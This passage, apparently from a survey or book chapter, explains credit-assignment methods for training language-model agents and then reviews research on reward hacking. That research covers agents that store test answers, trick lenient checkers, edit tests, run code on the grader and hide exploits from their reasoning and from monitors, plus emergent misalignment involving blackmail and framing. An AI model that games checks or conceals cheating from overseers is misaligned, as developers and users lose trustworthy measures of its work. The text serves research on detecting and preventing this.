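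$$\rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k}$$

They limit extreme values, multiply the result by the discounted final reward, standardise the product and add it to the GRPO advantage. In successful runs, they discard negative corrections.

The denominator uses an average in place of the action's original probability, which can change the ranking. The following invented run has three actions.

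| Action | Probability at the time | Probability in hindsight | Hindsight ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Only the third action looks better once the outcome is known, yet HCAPO gives it the lowest ratio because the model still assigns it a lower probability than the other two. Part of the method's success may therefore come from reinforcing actions to which the model already assigned a high probability. In WebShop, the average run took about 5.8 steps with HCAPO, compared with 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer redundant actions.

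Zhang classes HCAPO's scores as relative to the model because they reflect the model's after-the-fact estimates of plausibility, not the results of a replay from the same state.

### A ratio of two success rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action among successful runs is

$$h(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

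Dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ leaves only the two success probabilities. If the action always leads from $s$ to the same next state $s'$, and the chance of success from there depends only on $s'$, then

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

In the apple example, the chance of success is $3/15 = 0.2$ before the action and $3/5 = 0.6$ after going to the fridge, so the ratio is 3. Counting actions gives the same ratio, since all the successful attempts went to the fridge, compared with a third of all fifteen attempts, and $1/(1/3) = 3$. The two attempts that reached the fridge and failed later now get the same credit for that step as the three that succeeded.

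To estimate the success probabilities, GraphHCA merges all attempts at a task into one graph, in which identical states become one node. Goal states get the value 1 and failures 0. Every other state gets the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each one did, and multiplied by 0.95:

$$\hat\Phi(s) = 0.95 \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s')$$

The factor makes long detours worth less. It also guarantees that repeated updating converges to a single solution, even if the agents' paths contain loops. GraphHCA then takes the logarithm of each ratio and standardises the results across all steps taken from the same state. It raises success values below 0.01 to 0.01 so that the logarithm is defined.

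Standardising discards some of the information in the derivation. If the attempts go from a state to only two different next states, the standardised credit depends on which next state is better and how often the agent chose it, but not on how much better it is. In the apple example, the steps to the fridge get +1.41 and those to the table get −0.71. They would get the same credit even if the success rates after the two actions were 0.60 and 0.59.

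An earlier method, GraphGPO, also merges attempts into a graph, but it scores a state by its shortest observed path to the goal. If two states have equally short paths, a state from which one attempt in ten succeeded gets the same score as one from which all ten did. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in their formula with the best continuation, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

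The two assumptions hold only roughly in practice. The agent remembers its last two steps and has a limited number left, so its chance of success can differ between two visits to the same state. If only one step leaves a state, GraphHCA cannot compare it with another step, so it uses the score of the whole run.

### Weighting the run against the turn

The score of a run is always available, but it is a crude measure of what each turn contributed. A comparison between turns is more specific, but it may use only two or three attempts. GiGPO combines the two in fixed proportions. GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes the proportions from turn to turn.

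GACA relies more on the turn's own score when the model was uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the average negative log probability of the tokens in a turn, $H_t$, which is high when the model chose words it considered unlikely. Dividing by the average over the run gives $c_t = H_t/\bar{H}$. With the default settings, the weight of the turn score and the combined advantage are

$$\lambda_t = \min\big(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\big), \qquad A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{run}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t$$

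Suppose a run succeeded, with an advantage of +1, but one of its turns did worse than other attempts from the same state, with a step advantage of −1. If the model's uncertainty at that turn was half the run's average, $\lambda_t$ is 0.625 and the combined advantage is −0.25. If the uncertainty was 1.5 times the average, $\lambda_t$ is 0.875 and the combined advantage is −0.75.

The argument for this rule is that an uncertain model is probably choosing between different actions, and that choice may affect the outcome. Uncertainty is an imperfect sign of such a choice, because a model can also be uncertain only about how to phrase its reasoning. An experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld still supports the rule. GACA succeeded on 96.9% of the tasks, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed weight. Shuffling the uncertainty values among the turns of each run lowered success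 to 88.5%. The calculation reuses probabilities that training already needs and takes 0.09 seconds of a 372-second training step.

### Tracing credit back from the check

All these methods start from a final pass-or-fail score, although the program that produces it often tests several things separately. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses those separate results. In its example, an agent books a flight, and the program tests whether a booking exists, whether the price is within the budget and whether the route is right.

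VICT uses the log to link each part of the check to the actions that changed the relevant state, revealed the relevant evidence, committed the final choice or broke a rule. For a successful run, it looks for a small set of parts without which the score would drop. For a failed run, it looks for parts whose repair would raise the score, so that the correction applies to actions connected with what went wrong. VICT does this by recalculating the verdict, without new runs.

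Each part $j$ in this set gets a value $\hat\delta_j$, which VICT divides among the linked actions in proportion to their weights $w_{t,j}$. It then adds the sum to the run's advantage:

$$A_t = A^{\text{run}} + \lambda\,\text{clip}\Big(\sum_j \hat\delta_j \frac{w_{t,j}}{\sum_k w_{k,j}},\,-c,\,c\Big)$$

Suppose the flight agent succeeds with an advantage of +1, and the budget check has a value of 0.6. The action that filtered flights by price and the action that selected the flight have equal links to this check. With $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, each gets 0.3 more, for a total of 1.3. An action with no link keeps its +1.

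VICT needs no critic or additional attempts, but someone must expose the parts of the check for each kind of task and write the rules that link those parts to actions. Before using them, VICT tests whether the separate parts reproduce the original verdict on sample runs and on deliberately altered ones. Li and colleagues caution that a link makes an action eligible for credit but does not prove that the action was necessary.

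### Turns that the agent cites

Questions that require long web research often have no separate parts to check. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify its own important turns. On long tasks, the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. In each summary, and again at the end, it must cite the turns that supplied critical evidence.

An agent could cite everything, so Self-Credit compares the citations across attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same turn if they retrieve largely the same documents. The advantage of a turn is the run's advantage multiplied by a weight:

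$$A_t = w_t\,A^{\text{run}}$$

In a successful run, a cited turn gets a weight $\beta$ above 1. The weight rises further if at least two successful runs and no failed run cite a matching turn, and drops back to 1 if failed runs cite it too. In a failed run, a cited turn gets a weight above 1 only if at least two failed runs and no successful run cite it. All other turns keep a weight of 1.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1.5 and the higher weight for repeated successes is 2. In a successful run with an advantage of +1, a search that only this run cites gets +1.5, a search that two successes cite gets +2, and a search that a failed run also cites gets +1. The weights never change the sign of the advantage, so a useful search in a failed run still becomes less likely and a blunder in a successful run still becomes more likely. A critic or GraphHCA can correct both errors.

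Yin and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed set of documents. Self-Credit beat the strongest of the other reinforcement learning methods, which included GRPO and GiGPO, by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. But the test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. On GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of research questions, the margins were 4.9 and 4.7 points. The comparison of citations needs no extra attempts or calls to another model.

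Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, go further and add the model's opinion of its own progress to the reward. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment, which earns 0.1 if it is positive and loses 0.1 if it is negative. Twenty positive assessments earn 2, twice as much as success. Since this is not potential-based shaping, it can change which behaviour is best. Wang and colleagues therefore introduce the extra reward only after 40 training steps and phase it out by step 80. With a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, their method raised success from 83.6% to 95.3%. When the agent wrote the assessments but earned no reward for them, success still reached 92.2%, so most of the gain came from the agent reading its own assessments.

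### Reading the scores

The table shows success rates in percent for GRPO and for each method, with Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.7 | 77.6 → 90.8 | 56.8 → 65.0 | 66.1 → 72.8 | – |
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 | 8.3% |
| GraphHCA | 71.1 → 95.7 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 75.4 → 82.4 | 0.06% |
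| GACA | 72.8 → 96.9 | 77.6 → 98.2 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 66.1 → 83.6 | 0.02% |
| VICT | 72.8 → 91.0 | – | 56.8 → 81.7 | – | – |

Every method beats GRPO in every column, often by far more than the variation between runs. This is good evidence that dividing credit more finely helps in these two environments, but much weaker evidence about which method is best, because the rows do not all come from the same experiment.

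GRPO's reported scores differ between papers. For the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GRPO scores 77.6% in the results that Tan and colleagues copied from the GiGPO paper, 73.4% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 83.6% in Wang and colleagues'. On WebShop, Zhu and colleagues' GRPO agent reached 75.4%, more than the 73.8% that Tan and colleagues report for HCAPO, so the difference in setup raised the score by more than hindsight credit did. GiGPO also scored higher in Zhu and colleagues' setup, reaching 82.0% on WebShop, within half a point of GraphHCA.

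GACA's experiments let readers estimate how much of its reported gain comes from credit assignment. On ALFWorld with the small model, GACA scored 24.1 points more than the GRPO result quoted from the GiGPO paper. The same training program reached 85.9% using only the score of the whole run, which is 13.1 points above the quoted result. Those 13.1 points must come from other differences, such as GACA's 300 training updates or the choice of the best checkpoint. A fixed half-and-half mixture of run and turn scores added 7.1 points, and adjusting the mixture by uncertainty added the last 3.8. Each main GACA result comes from a single trained model, so another training run might divide the points differently.

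Zhang's survey audits 42 papers that propose credit methods, recording one entry per paper for each question. The sample is not random and predates GraphHCA, GACA, VICT and Self-Credit.

| Question | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Compared with a method that scores whole runs? | 40 |
| Tested the effect of the credit method separately? | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both sides? | 19 fully, 21 partly |
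| Gave a figure for the extra cost? | 21, and 2 gave a substitute figure |
| Repeated the training to measure variation? | 10 |
| Gave no measure of uncertainty at all? | 21 |

Most papers therefore make the right kind of comparison, but fewer than half do so under fully equal conditions, and only about a quarter repeat the training. Zhang concludes that the published scores cannot be used for a ranking across papers.

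The test environments also limit the conclusions. HCAPO's agents finished a WebShop task in about six steps, and the limit in the GACA experiments was 15 steps for WebShop and 50 for ALFWorld. Zhang notes that researchers have evaluated current methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Several methods now score above 95% on ALFWorld, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Nobody has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of computation is better used on precise credit for fewer runs or crude credit for more runs. Zhang suspects that precise credit is worthwhile on long tasks, where each run takes a lot of computation.

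### Precise credit for passing the check

All these methods divide the check's reward, so the check's mistakes carry over. In the four-move maze, random moves reach the goal with probability 6/256, which rises to 3/64 after a first move right or up. GraphHCA's ratio, calculated from these exact probabilities, is therefore 2 for right and up, and 0 for left and down. Like REINFORCE in the same maze, GraphHCA does not favour the instructed order.

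If a shortcut earns reward more reliably than the real task, turn-level credit favours the shortcut. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or write output that merely satisfies the test. It fixes the bug 80% of the time and then passes with probability 0.4, and it takes the shortcut 20% of the time and passes with probability 0.9. Its overall chance of passing is $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.5$. Dividing each action's pass probability by this gives a ratio of 0.8 for the real fix and 1.8 for the shortcut. GRPO also favours the shortcut on average, but it spreads the reward over all the other turns of the run. Turn-level credit reinforces the specific action that defeated the test and reduces the credit for the real fix.

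VICT uses the check in more detail than the other methods do, but it cannot reward an agent for meeting requirements that the check leaves out. In the log-archiving task from the TMax audit, an agent would earn nothing extra for writing the program in C as instructed, because no part of the test depends on the language. VICT's validation would not reveal this gap either, because it compares the separate parts with the existing test's verdict.

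## From 2024: agents that pass the check without doing the task

The 2016 parsers found spurious programs by accident, because they searched through thousands of programs and some returned the right answer. A language-model agent can often read the tests, or work out from the setting how its work will be scored, and then aim directly for a pass.

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "sort the list" and a file with three tests, which use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8, 6]. A program that shuffles each list passes all three with probability $\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{24}$, or 1 in 288. An agent that has read the file can write a program that recognises the three lists and returns stored answers. This program always passes but cannot sort any other list.

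Adding a visible test makes an accidental success less likely to pass, but an agent that can read the test simply stores a fourth answer. A single list that the agent has not seen would expose the program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this kind of tailoring visible-test overfitting. The term also covers subtler cases, such as a software repair whose logic follows the setup of a visible test and may fail elsewhere.

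Training favours the shortcut most on hard tasks. Any capable agent can write a program that sorts a list, and that program gets the same reward as one that returns stored answers. But suppose GRPO runs eight attempts at a task the agent cannot yet solve. If seven attempt the task and fail, while one returns stored answers and passes the check, only that one gets a positive advantage, so the update makes the agent more likely to store answers.

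In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them about systems that did what a task literally specified but not what was intended. They argue that the abilities of modern pretrained models can make such failures worse.

### Raising the measured score and lowering the true one

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the reward that training measures with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Reward hacking is then a change from a policy $\pi$ to a policy $\pi'$ that raises the first and lowers the second:

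$$J_{\text{measured}}(\pi') > J_{\text{measured}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of its tasks and passes the tests on exactly those. If it starts returning stored answers for every task, its measured score rises to 100% and its true score falls to 0%.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some change in behavior raises the measured reward but lowers the true one. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per room. If the measured reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms raises the measured reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the measured reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because switching to rooms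 that score higher on the measured reward never lowers the true one.

Even this second reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a measured score of 0.5 and a true score of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its measured score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, when all randomised policies are possible, a measured reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding, since training may never reach the harmful policy.

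The definition leaves out the common case of an agent that could not solve any of its tasks before it learned to store answers, because its true score was already zero and cannot fall. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a broader definition that covers any behaviour that raises the reward without solving the problem, obtains answers meant to stay hidden, or interferes with the measurement. This definition includes some failed attempts, and the paper records separately whether the behaviour could have changed the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, under which the measured and true rewards tend to rise together. In its traffic example, self-driving cars raise the average speed by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. Published rates of reward hacking can therefore differ just because they are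 based on different definitions.

### A flawed reward and a leaky environment

The reward in the sorting example is flawed because sorting three lists correctly does not establish that a program can sort. Even when the tests are thorough, the environment can leak the answer. For example, somebody may have left the reference solution in a folder that the agent can open, so the agent copies it and passes. A stricter test would not reject the copy, because it sorts every list correctly. But rewarding the copy in training teaches the agent to look for answers instead of solving problems, and counting it in an evaluation overstates what the agent can do.

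An environment also leaks if the agent can access the program that scores it and change the result. Researchers call this reward tampering, to distinguish it from reward gaming, where the agent leaves the scoring process alone. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too.

### A lenient checker and a strict one

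In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps on 1,461 hard problems from programming contests. The reward came mainly from a lenient checker that a submission could trick into reporting a pass. Hu and colleagues used a strict checker, which ran the same test cases but blocked three known tricks, only to audit the results.

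In one setting, the prompt described the tricks and then included a request to use them, permission to use them, no guidance, or one of two differently worded bans. With every model and every version of the prompt, the lenient pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost every lenient pass was false. Forbidding the tricks delayed them and made them somewhat less common but did not prevent them.

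The models could apparently solve hardly any of these problems honestly, so cheating was almost the only way to earn the main part of the reward. The experiment shows what training does in that situation, but a model that can solve half of its tasks has more to gain from honest work.

In another setting, the models learned about the tricks from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the training prompt did not mention the tricks. The documents described them as misaligned behaviour, but the lenient pass rate still rose above the strict one for all four models. The two Qwen models also sometimes passed the strict checker, mainly by returning stored answers. The strict checker protected the scoring process but reused the same test cases, so its pass rate was still too high.

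### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts violations without requiring anyone to read each agent's work. A language model altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating them. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the instruction implies 2. In the conflicting version, the tests require two incompatible results. The prompt told the agent to follow the instruction and to stop and report any faulty test.

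On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of self-contained contest problems. The project tasks were more complex, but agents also had more tools and files when working on them, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original project tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

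### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also misbehave outside coding. They told a model about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those exploits worked. They then tested it on unrelated tasks. As Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research, and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misconduct.

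Describing the exploits as acceptable in the training prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented the spread. The model still cheated on the coding tasks but did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with faulty tests, training five models in each condition. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. In one of the scenarios it draws on, the model can use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and in another it can frame a colleague to gain influence. The models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those given permission also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

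The permission prompt included the sentence "Your only goal is to pass the tests." A cheating program follows that instruction, so in the notation of the maze it belongs to $\mathcal{F}(x)$ and is no longer spurious. This may explain the effect, since the model is then not trained on examples of disobedience. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining links reward hacking with misconduct in general.

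They also tried to give the model this permission before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more leniently. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Its stated opinions therefore did not reliably predict what it would learn from later training.

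Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found weaker effects in four open models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits. The most misaligned of these models gave misaligned answers only 4.0% to 6.4% of the time on average, although one framed its colleague in 27% of trials. After training on documents about the exploits, one run averaged 12.8% misaligned answers and framed its colleague in 65% of trials.

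Permission did not clearly help in their experiment. Models with permission prompts had the highest rates on the blackmail and colleague tests, but the team trained only one small model with each prompt, so chance could explain this result. Two independent teams have now found that cheating spreads at least somewhat to other misconduct in open models, but only one found that permission prevents the spread.

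### Frontier agents

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 20 tasks that gave them an hour to repair a broken online service without seeing the checks. A language model then read the records of all 3,000 runs and gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, a category that includes questionable behaviour that mostly had no effect on the result. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, in which the agent aimed to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. An exploit is successful if it also earned the reward.

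The table shows how four judges classified the 2,272 runs that all of them scored.

| Judge | Honest | Suspicious | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 27.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7% | 65.1% | 3.2% |

One judge found some sign of cheating in 15% of runs, while another found it in 68%. The judges agreed more on which runs were more suspicious. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked the runs similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but put only 51% of them in the same category. They disagreed mainly about the thresholds between categories. All four judges found that clear exploits were rare. However, the comparison leaves out 728 runs, nearly all because a judge refused to score them, and those runs may not be typical.

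*Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, and that these attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. Hu and colleagues showed code from one of their cheating models to models they had not trained to cheat. After seeing ten examples from other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same trick in 84.9% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

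### Habit, guess or evasion

Gui considers the behaviour a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer. The controlled experiments show that training can produce such a habit. The models that Golechha and colleagues trained on documents had learned about the exploits but rarely used them before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, some used them regularly.

Models that are equally able to cheat can also differ in how often they do it unasked. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of exploits could each find about 35% of a new set of exploits when asked. Without being asked, one cheated in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%.

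Outsiders cannot inspect how frontier models were trained, so it is harder to establish whether those models acquired the habit in the same way. They take shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, which fits Gui's explanation, because a shortcut earns the most extra reward where honest attempts fail. But an agent without the habit might also look for other options once it runs out of honest ideas.

Some apparent cheating may be a reasonable guess at an unclear instruction. The loosest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but the agent could pass the tests only by violating the specification. An unclear instruction cannot explain other cases. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt did not ask them to pass the tests. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting project tasks under the strictest prompt, which told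 agents to stop and report the conflict.

The evidence that models knowingly evade the check comes mainly from what they write before they act. Hu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the written reasoning behind each confirmed exploit openly described the trick. The table shows how often the reasoning did so for each training prompt.

| Model | Asked to cheat | Neutral prompt | Told not to cheat |
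|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 100.0% | 88.6% |

The smaller Qwen model comes closest to evasion. It described its tricks openly until the prompt forbade them, and then it never mentioned them. After training with a prompt that called such tricks dangerously misaligned, it could still identify them as reward hacks in a multiple-choice test, but when asked about using them itself, it often claimed that they prevented reward hacking. The larger Qwen model left the tricks out of its reasoning even with the neutral prompt, when it had no prohibition to evade. Gemma usually described them even when the prompt forbade them.

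If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a trick, that is only weak evidence that the model is trying to hide it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the trick and no longer need to reason about it.

A false report can also be an honest mistake. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which the fault returned about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem after running a test that succeeded before the fault returned.

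Each of the three explanations probably applies to some cases, and a pass rate alone cannot distinguish between them. Varying the instruction while keeping the task the same can at least show how much of the cheating depends on the wording.

### Hidden and stricter tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the honest performance. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by changing the tests. Other models could still tailor their programs to the tests.

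Hiding the tests keeps an agent from exploiting them directly, but an agent inclined to pass without doing the task may look for the tests or the answers elsewhere. The agent also loses the help that visible tests often give in clarifying what an instruction means.

*Incident-Arena* uses stricter tests as well as hidden ones. One group of checks measures whether the service works while new requests keep arriving. The other tests whether the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, and whether the agent changed anything outside its permitted scope. Of the 3,000 runs, 1,139 passed both groups and 1,236 passed only one. Most of those 1,236 were probably honest failures, but a grader with only one group of checks would have rewarded many of them.

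Strict tests can still fail if the agent can access the grader. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues blame how they built the environment, which also left out the requirements for submitting a solution.

### Checklists drawn from the instruction

A checklist or rubric reward scores each requirement of the instruction separately. Someone, often a language model, lists the requirements, and a judge decides whether the agent met each one. With $c_j = 1$ if the agent met requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ for its importance, the reward is

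$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This can fix a check that covers less than the instruction. A checklist for the log-archiving task from the TMax collection would list the required language, so a program in Python would lose that point.

An average also lets an agent make up for breaking an essential requirement by meeting several minor ones. GRPO can then reinforce the best of several failed attempts as strongly as a lone success, as with the partial credit for counterexamples. Rewarding the agent only when it meets every requirement would prevent this, but the reward would then be a product, as with the combination lock, and sparse again. Neither rule rewards the agent for meeting a requirement that is missing from the list.

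Language models used as judges can also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested models that accepted or rejected submissions before release. These judges stopped most exploits, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most accepted more exploits when told that the submission had passed the lenient checker.

Persuasive writing could also mislead a judge. When Gemini models copied code from one another in a chain, comments justifying one of the tricks became more frequent and more convincing. An agent trained against a judge could learn to write such comments because they earn reward. The four judges in *Incident-Arena* also show how much a rubric score can depend on which judge applies it. Fu and colleagues did not use language models for final grading, to avoid designing a rubric.

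### Clearer instructions

On the conflicting contest problems in *ImpossibleBench*, the strictest prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. This prompt told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the specification and not to shape its code around such a test. With the same prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The benefit was much smaller on the project tasks, where switching from a looser prompt to the strict one lowered the rate from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

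Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop worked better on those tasks. When agents could end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses the same kind of faulty tests, combines both ideas in its instructions, which explicitly forbid bypassing the tests and tell the agent to abort and explain if it cannot complete the task.

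An agent can misuse this option by flagging tasks that are merely difficult. The designer has to decide how much to reward a flag in training, as with the answer NONE in the counterexample experiment. Training favours any exploit that works over an honest report if flags earn no reward, but the agent may stop trying if they earn too much.

The wording also doesn't change the reward. *ImpossibleBench* tested models after training, when a clear instruction could change their behaviour. Hu and colleagues forbade cheating throughout training but still rewarded it, and the models learned to cheat.

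### Auditing the tasks and the runs

Developers can also look for faulty tasks before training on them, as in the TMax audit. Fu and colleagues required each task to accept a reference repair and reject a run in which the agent did nothing. They also had other agents try to cheat on each task, then fixed the weaknesses those agents found.

Such an audit finds only the loopholes that the auditing agents can find. A policy may discover others as it improves during training, so the audit has to continue throughout. Repairing the environment also does not remove a habit the model already has. In Gui's tasks, the models still looked for the answer even though the environment was designed to prevent leaks.

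Auditing the agent's runs can catch what an audit of the tasks missed. Zhong and colleagues found that language models could detect 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on project tasks. An agent could exploit those gaps if training penalised only the cheating the monitor caught. Reading the agent's written reasoning does not always reveal cheating. After learning about the tricks from documents, Llama and Gemma hid or disguised nearly all of their confirmed exploits. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which penalising a model for revealing an exploit in its reasoning or final output taught it to conceal it.
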